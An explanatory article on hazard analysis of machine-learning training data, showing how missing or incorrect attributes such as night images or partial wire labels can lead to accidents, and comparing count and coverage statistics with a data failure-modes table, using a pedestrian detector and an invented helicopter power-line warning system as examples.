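# Hazard analysis of machine-learning training data: judging the safety impact of missing and incorrect attributes

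## How a fault in training data becomes a hazard

Hazard analysis of training data is a safety engineering technique for systems that contain machine learning. An analyst reviews the examples from which a model learns and asks, for each property, what harm could follow if the data lacked that property or recorded it wrongly. The result is usually a description in words of what could go wrong and how badly, sometimes with a probability. Carter, Chan and Vinegar, of a US Army research centre, and Rupert, of an engineering company, proposed the technique as "data hazard analysis" in *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Journal of System Safety, 2023). They objected that most ways of judging a data set compare how many samples show a property with how many should, and ignore the danger of lacking them. Researchers in computer vision and medicine have developed similar methods.

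### How a model gets its behaviour

A car that brakes by itself when a person steps into its path can use a camera, a machine-learning model (the detector) that finds pedestrians in the camera's images, and ordinary software that decides whether to brake. The detector learns what pedestrians look like from examples rather than from a written description. Its developers collect many thousands of street images, and people draw a box around each object and give the box a label such as "pedestrian" or "bicycle". An image with its labelled boxes is a sample, and the samples make up the training data set.

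The detector starts training with arbitrary numbers, called weights, and uses them to produce boxes for a batch of images. A program measures how far these boxes differ from the human-labelled ones and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This loop repeats many times before the developers freeze the weights, which then determine how the detector responds to any image. The process is called supervised learning because the labels guide the training. Developers keep two other sets of samples separate from the training data set: a validation set for comparing versions of the model during development, and a test set for measuring the finished model.

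Training normally reduces the average error over all samples. As the National Academies explain in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), learning methods tend to reach a low overall error by doing worse on rare cases and better on common ones. If one pedestrian in a thousand appears at night, missing all of them lowers a detector's overall detection rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. A model can also learn to rely on anything that happens to accompany a label. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A detector trained only on daylight images could similarly rely on the shadow at a person's feet.

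No one can collect an image for every combination of street, weather and clothing, so developers have to assume that the model will produce sensible outputs for inputs that lie between the samples. A grey afternoon may well lie between a sunny one and a rainy one, but if all the images were taken in daylight, the assumption doesn't cover an unlit road at midnight.

### What conventional software assurance loses

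The contrast is clearest in aviation, which has the strictest practices. Under the DO-178C standard, engineers turn what an aircraft system must do into high-level software requirements, refine those into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. They keep links in both directions, a practice called traceability, so a reviewer can trace any piece of code to the requirement that justifies it, or any requirement to its code and tests.

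The car's braking logic could pass through this process. A low-level requirement might command full braking when the distance to an obstacle falls below a certain value, and a tester can try values on either side of it. The detector can have a high-level requirement, such as finding 98 percent of pedestrians within forty metres, but it meets that requirement through millions of weights, and no reviewer can identify which ones handle night-time conditions. According to slides on a draft aviation standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), people design conventional software for other people to read and audit, while the machine develops the low-level design of a learned model, which nobody can trace directly to functional needs.

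Structural coverage, the share of the code that tests have run, also stops being a useful measure for neural networks. Software testers treat code that no test has reached as a warning. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that every input exercises all the neurons of a neural network to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100 percent coverage.

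The training data takes the place of the missing requirements. The National Academies treat a learned component's set of training examples as its specification. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, likewise holds that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. A gap in the data is therefore a gap in the specification. It is easier to miss than a gap in a written specification, which engineers read line by line, because nobody examines a million images that closely.

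To make up for the loss, Carter and colleagues propose two additions to the assurance process. Data assurance would show that the data set is correct, complete and representative of the conditions of use. Learning assurance would show that developers designed, trained and tested the model adequately. Aviation has not yet settled how much such additions can replace. The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard is still a draft, and the page of the responsible working group, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists a target date of 31 December 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to public comments on its first proposed rules on AI, as the aviation journalist Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

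### Three things called an attribute

Carter and colleagues want analysts to examine the "features, attributes, and classes" in a data set, along with its samples, signals and sources, but they do not clearly distinguish these terms. "Attribute" alone has three meanings, and the meanings of "missing" and "incorrect" depend on which of the three applies.

| What "attribute" refers to | Example | Missing | Incorrect |
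|---|---|---|---|
| A condition that the sample shows | Night | No image, or almost none, shows a pedestrian at night | The catalogue lists images taken at dusk as night images |
| A field recorded for the sample | A light-meter reading stored with the image | The field is blank | The meter stuck at its noon value |
| An annotation attached to the sample | A box with the label "pedestrian" | A person in the image has no box | The box has the label "bicycle", or sits beside the person |

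An absent condition is the hardest of these to notice because nothing in the data marks it as missing. By contrast, a short program can list every blank field, and developers can then fill the blanks with estimates, which is called imputation. In *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety*, Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues (2023) could estimate missing values in the records of diabetes patients, but they could not compensate for whole groups of patients who were not in the records.

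Incorrect values look just like correct ones unless they are absurd. A simple check catches a negative body mass index, as Ryan Conmy and colleagues remark, but it misses a plausible wrong value, such as a noon light reading attached to an image taken at four in the afternoon.

A photograph shows whatever light there was, so an error about its lighting condition lies in the record. Such an error mainly misleads people. For example, a developer who counts dusk images mislabelled as night believes that the data set covers night. Simulated images come closest to an exception because the condition they show can itself be wrong, as when a rendered night street lacks the headlamp glare that a real camera would capture.

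A missing bounding box can have the same effect as a wrong label, because detector training usually counts any part of an image outside the boxes as background. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian in a dark image, training pushes the weights towards treating dim human figures as background.

### Terms from safety engineering

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. A detector that misses a person in one image has made an error, but it may detect the person in the next image. A hazard arises when the car keeps moving towards the person without braking.

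Severity is how bad the harm could be. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, grades failures from "no safety effect" through minor, major and hazardous to catastrophic. The grade "hazardous" is easily confused with the term "hazard". The training company Sassofia (2024) describes hazardous failures as including those that seriously injure or kill a relatively small number of occupants, and catastrophic failures as those that cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

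A functional hazard assessment lists what a system is supposed to do, how each function could fail, and how severe the result would be. According to an aviation manual, *Functional Hazard Assessment* (2015), the assessment can begin with only a description of the system's high-level functions, so engineers first carry it out while they are still defining the system. For the car, one function is "detect pedestrians ahead". It can fail by missing a person, or by reporting one who is not there, in which case the car brakes hard with traffic behind it. Because severity is rated for failures of functions, an analyst of training data has to take the ratings from this assessment. The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE still requires the assessment for systems that use machine learning, and does not apply to any component that the assessment places in the two most demanding of aviation's assurance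 levels, A and B.

The operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work (for instance motorways, by day, in good weather), determines whether missing data matters. If the manufacturer restricts automatic braking to daylight, a lack of night images is not in itself a data gap, provided the car can reliably detect nightfall. The National Academies warn that this detection may depend on a learned component that makes errors of its own.

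Studies of training data repeatedly use two methods to find what can go wrong. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace each failure to its effect one level higher, usually one failure at a time. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through a design and asks what guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "instead" would mean at each point. For night images, "no" would mean that the data set has none, and "less" that it has too few. Carter and colleagues start from FMEA, and Ryan Conmy and colleagues from HAZOP.

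### From data gap to accident

Ryan Conmy and colleagues trace how a shortfall in training data can end in harm. Applied to the car, their chain has five steps.

1. **Data gap.** The developers photographed streets during working hours, so the training data set shows almost no pedestrians at night.
2. **Latent fault in the model.** The detector performs poorly in the dark. Nothing reveals this as long as the images are bright.
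3. **Escape from verification.** The developers measure the detector on the test set and it passes.
4. **Escape from integration testing.** Engineers install the detector in a car and drive it, and the fault still does not show.
5. **Hazard in operation.** A customer drives down an unlit road, somebody crosses, and the car does not brake.

The third step can happen even to careful developers. They commonly collect one body of data and divide it into training, validation and test sets, so a condition missing from the whole is missing from every part. Including a few night images may not be enough to expose the fault. Suppose the test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 100 of them at night, and the detector finds 99 percent of the daytime pedestrians but only half of those at night. It finds 9,851 in all, or 98.5 percent, and meets the requirement of 98 percent. The National Academies recommend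 that a separate team draw up its own data requirements for verification, which at least gives a second group a chance to think of including night images. Ryan Conmy and colleagues consider complete verification of a learned component impossible in all but the most trivial cases.

Integration testing is also limited because engineers cannot always arrange the conditions they need. Ryan Conmy and colleagues mention the weather in drone flight trials as an example. In the car example, engineers would need a person standing in a dark road, and they cannot responsibly ask anyone to do that.

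Their paper gives two short examples. In one, a self-driving car's object detector learns from images that include dogs. The boxes and labels are all correct, but every dog appears from the side, so the detector may miss a dog facing the car, and a collision may follow. Checking the labels would not reveal this fault, and counting the dogs might not either.

The other example concerns a component that decides whether a drone should turn back in bad conditions. Each training sample contains atmospheric readings along a planned route and is labelled safe or unsafe. Very few samples include temperatures below freezing, and their other readings vary widely, so the model has no consistent pattern to learn. The component may therefore judge a freezing route safe and let the drone fly on until ice, or the effect of cold on its battery, brings it down. Because the data does include some freezing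 samples, this gap is easier to overlook than if there were none.

Ryan Conmy and colleagues also compare the dog example to a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle. By their account, the system did not consistently recognise the bicycle from the side, and the driving controller could not predict her path quickly enough. They do not establish that training data caused the inconsistent recognition, and the slow prediction they describe is a separate weakness outside the detector.

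In each of these cases, the component does what its training led it to do, and nothing breaks. Debouk, writing in the same *Journal of System Safety* issue as Carter and colleagues, explains that the car industry's older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from a system that is working normally but has an incomplete specification or a technical limitation. Such a fault can lie dormant until circumstances bring it out, as when the car meets a pedestrian after dark. US aircraft regulations include a similar concept. *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* defines a "significant latent failure" as one that would become hazardous or catastrophic in combination with some other specific failure or event.

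The chain from data fault to hazard can also stop at any step. A radar may detect the person the camera missed, or the driver may brake. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) object on these grounds to analyses that treat training data or models in isolation. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system and that such analyses overlook hazards that come from interactions between components. Their objection is fair, because a list of gaps in a data set is little help in judging danger until someone traces the effects of each gap through the rest of the car.

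The assurer, who judges whether the evidence for a system is good enough, therefore has to work out which missing or wrong attributes could hurt someone. This is difficult because every data set lacks countless things. The street images may contain no pedestrians at night and no pedestrians in purple hats, and you can't tell from the images that the first absence is deadly and the second probably harmless. That takes knowledge of what the car is for, where it will drive and what makes a person hard to pick out. Carter and colleagues want analysts to apply this knowledge before anyone collects images, while it can still change what the developers photograph.

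## What counts and coverage statistics show, and what they miss

To check whether their street images are good enough, developers usually start by counting them. Counting is part of data verification, in which a program compares the collected data with stated requirements and lists the shortfalls. Carter and colleagues name ten techniques for data verification and describe their common goal as showing with numbers that a data set completely represents the operational design domain. Although the techniques compute very different things, they all work on data and attributes that people have already chosen to record, and they include no information about harm unless someone adds it.

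### Counting samples

The simplest check needs a catalogue of each image's attributes and a target number of images for each attribute or combination of attributes. A program counts the matching images and subtracts each count from its target. A pass means the developers collected what they planned to collect.

Suppose the car's training data set has 100,000 images and the plan requires at least 200 samples of every listed combination, but two combinations fall short.

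| Combination | Samples | Target | Shortfall | If the detector misses the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing an unlit road | 20 | 200 | 180 | The car may hit them |
| Pedestrian on a footbridge over the road, in rain | 20 | 200 | 180 | The car passes underneath |

The count check fills in every column except the last, which requires someone to consider where the person is standing relative to the car. The two gaps have identical counts. From the counts alone, a team that can collect only 180 more images has no reason to prefer either gap, and it may well choose the footbridge because it is easier to photograph.

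If the plan had instead asked for 2,000 people on unlit roads and 20 on wet footbridges, the count check would have flagged the dangerous gap and passed the harmless one. But someone has to judge the danger to set those targets, and that judgment is already hazard analysis.

Counts are easier to interpret in a test set than in a training set. If a detector is tested on 20 pedestrians, picked at random from those it will meet on unlit roads, it may find them all. An engineer can then be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 14 percent of pedestrians on those roads. With 200 pedestrians and no misses, the limit falls to about 1.5 percent. No comparable formula gives the number of training samples a neural network needs.

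The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent. Twenty seconds of video at ten frames per second yields 200 images, but they may all show one person in one coat crossing one road. Nagy (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior during Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, discusses this problem as "effective sample size". Nagy also warns developers against counting the two corners of a smiling mouth as two attributes, because they move together.

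### Three requirements for driving data

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives three sample requirements that a program could largely check. The researchers work at the chip company Qualcomm and follow ISO/PAS 8800, an automotive specification for AI safety.

- The real-world test set must contain at least 2,200 frames.
- The training and validation sets must contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. (The task is semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel.)
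- Annotated pedestrians must be no more than 70 percent occluded, meaning hidden behind something else.

The pass marks are exact. A set of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have annotations. A pedestrian passes at 70.0 percent hidden but fails at 70.1 percent, and a recorded value of 70.0 percent passes even if the measurement was faulty.

All 2,200 frames could still come from the same sunny afternoon, and the 10,000 annotated images could include no night scenes. Abbaspour and colleagues leave reviewers to establish that 10,000 is enough by tracing the number back to the requirements on the AI system. The occlusion requirement sets only an upper limit, so a data set in which every pedestrian is fully visible meets it.

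A hazard analyst would start with the accident, such as a child stepping out between two parked vans. Early braking would help most at the moment when 80 percent of the child is hidden, but the requirement keeps such images out of the data set. There may be a good reason for this, since annotators can hardly outline a person they can barely see. The analyst would then want to know how the detector responds to such a child, and whether radar or a lower speed beside parked vehicles could make up for a miss. Within the permitted range, the analyst would probably add a minimum, such as 500 pedestrians who are 40 to 70 percent hidden, including some children and some people at night.

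Abbaspour and colleagues use the three requirements to illustrate test methods and do not present them as sufficient. They cite missing night-time images as an example of an incomplete data set, and also recommend hazard analysis.

*Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models* (Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, 2024) uses "completeness" in a much weaker sense, for how many recorded values are present rather than blank. It is one of six measures of data quality in the paper, each running from 0 to 1. A data set of only daytime images would get the top score if every field were filled in. Class balance, another of the six, compares the number of samples in each class, so it would not reveal the missing night images either.

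### Comparing the data with a list of priorities

Nagy's Training Set Alignment Test compares expert judgement with how often attributes occur in the data. Before the data exist, experts rank the attributes by their importance to what the system has to do. Once the data exist, a program ranks the same attributes by frequency. A weighted calculation then scores the agreement between the two rankings as a percentage, with 100 for a perfect match. Nagy recommends rejecting anything that scores below 50 percent, even under the most tolerant requirements. In a trial with simulated data for a mock military project, one class of output scored 80 percent.

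Because the test compares rankings, it can hide very small counts. If night ranks third in both importance and frequency, it matches perfectly whether it appears in 20,000 images or 20.

Nagy's other measure, the source-to-attribute ratio, does use amounts. Developers first divide the attributes into primary ones, which the system expects in normal operation, and secondary ones, which serve as a backup when, for example, a sensor fails. For each class, they then calculate the share of attributes that are primary and the share of samples that are primary. They plot the two shares as a point on a grid that the team has already coloured green, yellow and red. For example, a class with 5 primary attributes out of 10 and 7,000 primary samples out of 10,000 is plotted at (0.5, 0.7).

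The colour determines how much evidence the developers must provide. In the green zone, they show the data, the model's success rates and the alignment score. In yellow, they must also explain why the model can still handle unexpected situations. In red, they must explain how someone or something will supervise the model when those situations occur. Two of the five classes in Nagy's trial fell in the green zone, two in yellow and one in red.

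These two measures come closer to hazard analysis than a plain count does, but importance to the task is different from severity of harm. Nagy wants primary attributes to have more samples than secondary ones. If a team treats daylight as the normal condition and darkness as the exception, this rule leads it to collect fewer images of the condition where a miss is more likely. Nagy does require some samples from every group, so none is entirely missing.

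Developers need some way to set priorities because they cannot collect everything. Nagy's trial had only 17 attributes, but he counted 9,580 possible combinations of present and absent attributes. He ran 15,000 simulations, fewer than two per combination on average.

### Finding empty regions

Coverage measures estimate how much of the range of possible conditions the samples reach. For numerical fields, developers can divide each range into intervals. Two fields, such as light level and distance, form a grid of square cells. A third field makes the cells cubes, and further fields make them hypercubes. Hypercube coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one sample. Six fields with ten intervals each make a million cells, so 100,000 images could fill at most a tenth of them. Someone therefore has to decide which cells matter before setting a sensible pass mark.

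"Boxing Clever", another technique that Carter and colleagues list, measures coverage without a fixed grid. A program rescales every field to run from 0 to 1, places a box of the same size around each sample, and counts the other samples inside. A low count indicates a thinly sampled region. If the box contains no other samples, the sample is an outlier, which could be a recording error or a rare event worth keeping. The program also grows empty boxes from random starting points until they reach samples, which reveals large regions with no data.

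An empty box that spans low light and short distances would show the developers that they have no close-up images from dark streets, a combination they might never have thought to check. But the size of an empty region is a poor guide to its danger. The largest one might be an unrealistic combination, such as bright sunlight at midnight, so someone who knows roads has to review the results. The method also needs meaningful recorded numbers, such as a light reading, and does not work well on raw pixels.

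### Combinatorial coverage

Many attributes of a street scene are categories rather than numbers, and for these, researchers have borrowed a measure from software testing. A t-way combination fixes the values of t attributes, so "night and rain" is a 2-way combination. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a 2022 paper, defines the t-way coverage of a data set D as

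CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where |Dᵗ| is the number of different t-way combinations that appear in the data, and |Uᵗ| is the number of valid ones that could appear.

Three attributes with two values each (pedestrian or cyclist, day or night, dry or rain) give 6 single values, 12 pairs and 8 triples. Suppose the data set contains only pedestrians on dry days, cyclists on rainy days and cyclists on dry nights. The developers then add one image of a pedestrian on a rainy night.

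| Data set | 1-way coverage | 2-way coverage | 3-way coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra image | 6 of 6 (100%) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| After the extra image | 6 of 6 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

At first, every value appears at least once, so 1-way coverage is 100 percent even though no pedestrian appears at night. The extra image supplies all three missing pairs and brings 2-way coverage to 100 percent. The data set then has only one pedestrian at night and still has none on a dry night.

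Raising t exposes more gaps but soon becomes impractical. Twenty attributes with three values each have 1,710 pairs, 30,780 triples and 392,445 combinations of four. Testers usually keep t low because they assume that most failures involve only a few interacting factors (*TestifAI*, 2026). If a detector fails only when darkness, dark clothing and a partly hidden body coincide, full 2-way coverage does not guarantee that the dataset contains an image with all three.

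A combination can also count as covered with only a single image, although a neural network generally needs many examples to learn from. In ordinary software, by contrast, one test of a combination can be enough to expose a bug. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, acknowledge that one data point can satisfy their coverage measure for a critical scenario, and suggest checking the proportions as well.

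Proportions are hard to interpret too. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often each combination occurs in a training data set. When the frequencies were uneven, performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose, and adding data did not always remove the effect. This was a pilot study with one open data set and several classical learning algorithms, so the results may not apply to image detectors. But they suggest that developers should not assume that evening out the counts will improve a model.

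### Conditions that nobody listed

Sahu and Carlan also show that data with nearly perfect coverage can lack an entire weather condition. They trained a model to mark railway tracks in images and measured 2-way coverage using hand-chosen labels. The data covered 712 of 714 pairs, or 99.7 percent. The weather labels for the test images were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. When they added artificial fog to all the test images, the model's score, which measures how well the marked areas overlap the true ones, dropped from 57.68 to 43.87 percent.

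Real fog may affect the model differently, and the model was not very good to begin with. Still, the problem did not show up in the coverage figure, because coverage is measured only against the values the developers list. In the small street example, adding "fog" as a third kind of weather raises the number of possible pairs from 12 to 16 and lowers 2-way coverage from 100 to 75 percent, even though the images stay the same.

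What full coverage guarantees also depends on how testers divide the conditions into factors. *M³-Test* (2026) uses altered images and text to test models that answer questions about pictures. If testers treat "image variant" and "text variant" as two factors, full 2-way coverage requires every image variant to be tested with every text variant. If they split each variant into a type of alteration and a level, they can reach full 2-way coverage with fewer tests, but the guarantee is weaker. *M³-Test* therefore judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes as well as by its coverage.

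Developers can find missing combinations by comparing the training data with what a system meets in use. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure for this called set difference combinatorial coverage. It is the share of combinations in the operating data that do not occur in the training data, so a lower figure is better. If the car's logs contain all 12 pairs and its training data contain 9, the figure is 3 out of 12, or 25 percent. The logs can reveal a combination that the developers thought too rare to collect. But if neither dataset records fog, the measure cannot reveal missing combinations that involve fog.

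There is some evidence that the measure helps predict errors. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) reports that earlier work by Lanus and others found that a data set with greater coverage led to a better model. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) found that how well coverage predicts errors depends on the data set. Cody and Freeman improved the predictions on six open data sets by first learning a representation that moves samples of different classes further apart. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) proposes combinatorial testing as a way to describe the conditions a model can handle and to recognise when it is leaving them. None of this work ranks errors by the harm they could cause.

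Measuring what happens inside the network may not remove the need for a list. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, a method that generates inputs until they exercise chosen combinations of neurons. But *M³-Test* cites an evaluation in which tests with higher neuron coverage did not reliably find more defects. Sahu and Carlan altered images of stop signs to produce neuron patterns that were missing from their test set, and the model failed to recognise 98.33 percent of the resulting signs. An analyst would have to establish whether a driver could ever meet such a sign before treating these failures as a hazard.

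### Feature importance, clustering and cross-validation

Carter and colleagues also list standard data science tools, including feature importance, which estimates how much each field contributes to a model's predictions. A common method uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on different random parts of the data. A program shuffles the values of one field among the samples and measures how much the predictions get worse. If they get much worse, the model relies on that field.

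Importance scores can be misleading when a condition is absent from the data. If every image was taken in the daytime, the field "day or night" never varies, so shuffling it changes nothing. Its importance is zero and it ranks at the bottom of the list, even though the data set has no night images. Even for attributes with some variation, Lanus, Lee and colleagues found that importance scores did not predict how uneven data would affect performance.

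Carter and colleagues suggest using clustering, which groups similar items, to find redundant fields. If the measured light level rises and falls with the hour of the day, a developer may keep only the hour. Dropping the light level is harmless until the car enters an unlit tunnel at noon, where it is dark despite the hour.

In k-fold cross-validation, developers divide the data into k parts, often five or ten. They train a model on all parts but one, test it on the part they left out, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. This gives k error figures, and *SOAK* (2024) warns that a single figure from one split can mislead. If the errors are all low and similar, that suggests the result does not depend on a lucky division. But if all the parts contain only daytime images, the errors don't measure how well the model works at night.

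### Where the statistics help a hazard analyst

Carter and colleagues call these checks complementary to hazard analysis, which identifies the attributes the data should contain. The checks establish whether the developers collected them. For example, an analyst's warning about unlit roads is of little use if the plan asks for 2,000 images of them and nobody notices that the photographers delivered only 300.

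Counting is also more repeatable than expert judgement. Two correct programs applied to the same catalogue will find the same 20 samples, while two analysts may disagree about how dangerous a gap is. Developers can rerun the programs whenever the data change, even on millions of images, which no team could inspect by hand. *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, documentation for the software tool DataEval, describes automated checks for balance, diversity, coverage and completeness. Users of the tool still have to combine an analysis of the recorded attributes with their own knowledge of the domain to judge whether the data represent the real conditions of use.

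To connect data quality to safety more directly, Werner and colleagues suggest deliberately degrading a data set to a chosen quality score, for example by deleting values, and observing how the model's performance changes. Engineers can then work out whether the loss of performance could make the whole system fail and decide whether to improve the data source. In the car, they could blank out a growing share of the light readings and look for the point at which the detector starts to miss people. The experiment measures the loss of performance, but the engineers still have to work out which of the missed people would be in the car's path.

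## Building a failure table for a data set

Carter and colleagues propose a data FMEA, a failure modes and effects analysis of the contents of a data set. Before anyone collects a sample, analysts fill in a table to work out which shortfalls in the data could hurt someone. Each row describes one possible shortfall and traces its effects through the model to the aircraft or car.

### What the analysts start with

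The analysts need three inputs. The functional hazard assessment gives them the failures that matter and the severity of each. The data requirements set out what the data set must contain. The plan of data sources states where the samples will come from, and can include an experimental design that explains which data the project needs and why.

They then go through the planned data set item by item. Carter and colleagues do not define the kinds of item, so here is one plausible reading for a camera that warns helicopter pilots of power lines.

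| Item | In the power-line data | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | The background behind a wire | No wire appears in front of trees |
| Feature | The contrast between a wire and its background | Image compression smooths the contrast away |
| Sample | One image with its labelled wires | The label covers half of a wire |
| Signal | The video stream from the camera | Automatic exposure turns thin wires white against a bright sky |
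| Source | A public data set filmed by inspection drones | Every wire is only a few metres away |

Some of these failures have simple checks. For compression, Abbaspour and colleagues suggest training one model on the original images and another on the compressed ones, comparing their scores, and adding extra tests for rare but dangerous scenes.

Carter and colleagues compare the procedure to a software interface FMEA, which SAE International describes in its guide ARP5580. In that kind of analysis, engineers study the values that one piece of software passes to another. They ask what the receiving software would do if a value were missing, incomplete, out of date or wrong. A data set is also something that one group hands over to another, since the people who collect and label the images pass them to the people who train the model. The same four questions therefore work quite well:

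- Missing: no image shows a wire in front of trees.
- Incomplete: the label stops halfway along the wire.
- Out of date: the images show bare winter trees, and the helicopter will fly in summer.
- Wrong: an annotator labelled a fence as a wire.

One limit of this comparison is that a program will often stop or report an error when a number it requires is missing, whereas a training program runs normally on a data set with no forests in it.

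Faults in a training set are specific to machine learning, but their consequences also occur in other systems. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that such faults can only raise the error rate, so the failure is always an incorrect output for some input. Since "wrong output" would therefore be true of every row, the column for the effect on the model should give the kind of input for which errors become more likely, because that determines where and when the aircraft is in danger.

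### Why the table comes before the data

Starting early lets developers focus on the attributes that matter most for safety while changes are still easy to make. Adding a wooded valley to a flight plan takes a few minutes, but developers who discover the need for it later have to hire the helicopter again, label the new images and retrain the model.

Carter and colleagues list the plan of data sources as an input to the table, but they also want the table built before the sources are identified. The simplest way to reconcile these is to do the analysis twice. On the first pass, analysts use the data requirements to decide what to look for. On the second, they read the draft plan and check what the chosen sources would leave out.

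The second pass would have been useful to Gwizdała, Oner and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Based Power Line Cables and Pylons Detection for Low Flying Aircraft*, who built a real detector of this kind and ran it in flight. Several public data sets of power lines already existed when they started, but each had a limitation:

- Two related sets contain 860 small images between them, with the wires fairly close and often clearly visible.
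- Another was filmed by a drone flying close to the lines, which suits inspection work.
- A set of 6,000 very detailed photographs shows wires from the ground, mostly in towns.

A pilot needs a warning while the wire is still hundreds of metres away and barely visible. A developer could have combined all of these data sets and had thousands of wires, but almost none that looked like the ones a pilot must avoid. Gwizdała and colleagues recorded their own images from aircraft and used one public data set made by others for the same purpose.

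### A constructed example: warning pilots of power lines

The project in this example is invented, along with its plan and its severity ratings. The facts about wire strikes are real.

A company wants to sell a camera system for helicopters that fly low in daylight and clear air. A model marks the wires in each image and shows them on a display. Ordinary software sounds a warning if the helicopter is flying towards one. The functional hazard assessment lists three failures:

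- The system gives no warning of a wire ahead. This is major, because the pilot is still looking out.
- The system gives no warning when the pilot cannot see ahead either. This is hazardous.
- The system warns of a wire that does not exist. This is minor.

The data requirements ask for 20,000 images of wires at distances of 200 to 1,000 metres. The plan of data sources is as follows:

- The helicopter will film river crossings from an official list of wires that carry marker balls, which are large coloured spheres that make a wire easier to see.
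- It will fly between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. in June.
- Annotators will draw a line along each wire for as far as they can see it.

The plan is quite reasonable, because listed crossings are easy to find, midday light is steady, and annotators should not guess. It would also deliver all 20,000 images, so it would pass a check that only counted wires. An analyst who compared the plan with the hazard assessment could write these four rows before the first flight.

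| Failure in the data | Cause | Effect on the model | Effect on the flight | Severity | Check | Disposition (what the team decides to do) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wires against forest | All flights go to river crossings, where wires appear against sky or water | Misses wires among branches, or finds them only at close range | Late warning or none as the helicopter descends towards a clearing | Major | Count wires by background and distance; test on separate forest flights | Add flights over wooded valleys |
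| No low sun | All flights take place around midday in June | Misses wires in glare | No warning while the sun also dazzles the pilot | Hazardous | Calculate the angle between the sun and the camera's view for every image | Add morning and evening flights; until tests succeed, show "unavailable" when facing a low sun |
| Wires labelled for only part of their length | Annotators stop where a wire fades from view | Treats faint stretches of wire as background | The display shows a wire that ends early, and the pilot steers for the apparent gap | Hazardous | A second annotator traces a sample of wires from pylon to pylon | Change the instructions; relabel; stop displaying the ends of wires |
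| Marker balls in every image with wires | The list contains only marked crossings | Relies on the balls and misses bare wires | No warning of an unmarked wire | Major | Count wires with and without balls; paint the balls out of test images | Add unmarked wires |

The forest row, the most straightforward of the four, concerns an absent attribute. From above, a pilot sees most wires against the ground, and Gwizdała and colleagues note that most of the backgrounds in their images are terrain. The check should count background and distance together, because five hundred wires against forest would be little help if the helicopter filmed them all from fifty metres away.

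Low sun is worse because it affects the camera and the pilot at the same time. The "major" rating for a missed wire assumes that the pilot might still see it, and glare makes that less likely just when the model is most likely to fail. Light affects visibility even without glare. Careless (2007), in *Helicopters Magazine*, quotes the wire-strike consultant Robert Feerst as saying that a very small change in outdoor light can make a visible wire invisible. Low sun is easy to check for, because a program can work out the sun's position from the time and place of each image and compare it with the direction of the camera. The aircraft can use the same calculation to show "unavailable" without a learned component.

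Partial labels are an incorrect attribute, and the harm they do depends on how the model learns. The model of Gwizdała and colleagues estimates the distance from each point in the image to the nearest wire, on a scale from 0 on the wire to 1 at 128 pixels or more. Suppose the invented company uses the same design, and an annotator draws only the first 1,200 pixels of a wire that crosses 2,000 pixels of an image. Along the undrawn part, the training target climbs from 0 to 1 over the first 128 pixels and stays at 1 for the other 672. Those 672 pixels lie on a wire but have the same target as empty sky. Training therefore penalises the model for correctly detecting the wire there, just as it would penalise a model for detecting a pedestrian who has no box.

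Testing may not reveal the problem. If the same annotators label the test images under the same instructions, a model that finds the whole wire scores worse than one that stops where the annotators stopped. The check therefore needs someone who uses a different method, such as tracing each wire from one pylon to the next or looking at neighbouring video frames in which the wire is clearer.

The marker balls are harder to classify because nothing in the images is wrong and nothing seems to be missing. The data set lacks wires without balls, but an analyst who asks only about absent conditions can easily overlook that. The model could use the balls as a shortcut, like the snow behind the bears, and find wires without learning what a wire looks like. The system would then give its best warnings about the wires that pilots can already see most easily. An analyst can test for this directly by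 painting the balls out of some test images. If the model stops detecting the wires, it was relying on the balls.

Gwizdała and colleagues describe earlier methods that use pylons as a clue to where wires are, but note that a system still has to detect wires when their supports are out of view. An analyst should probably add a fifth row for wires with no pylon in the picture.

### How firm the severity ratings are

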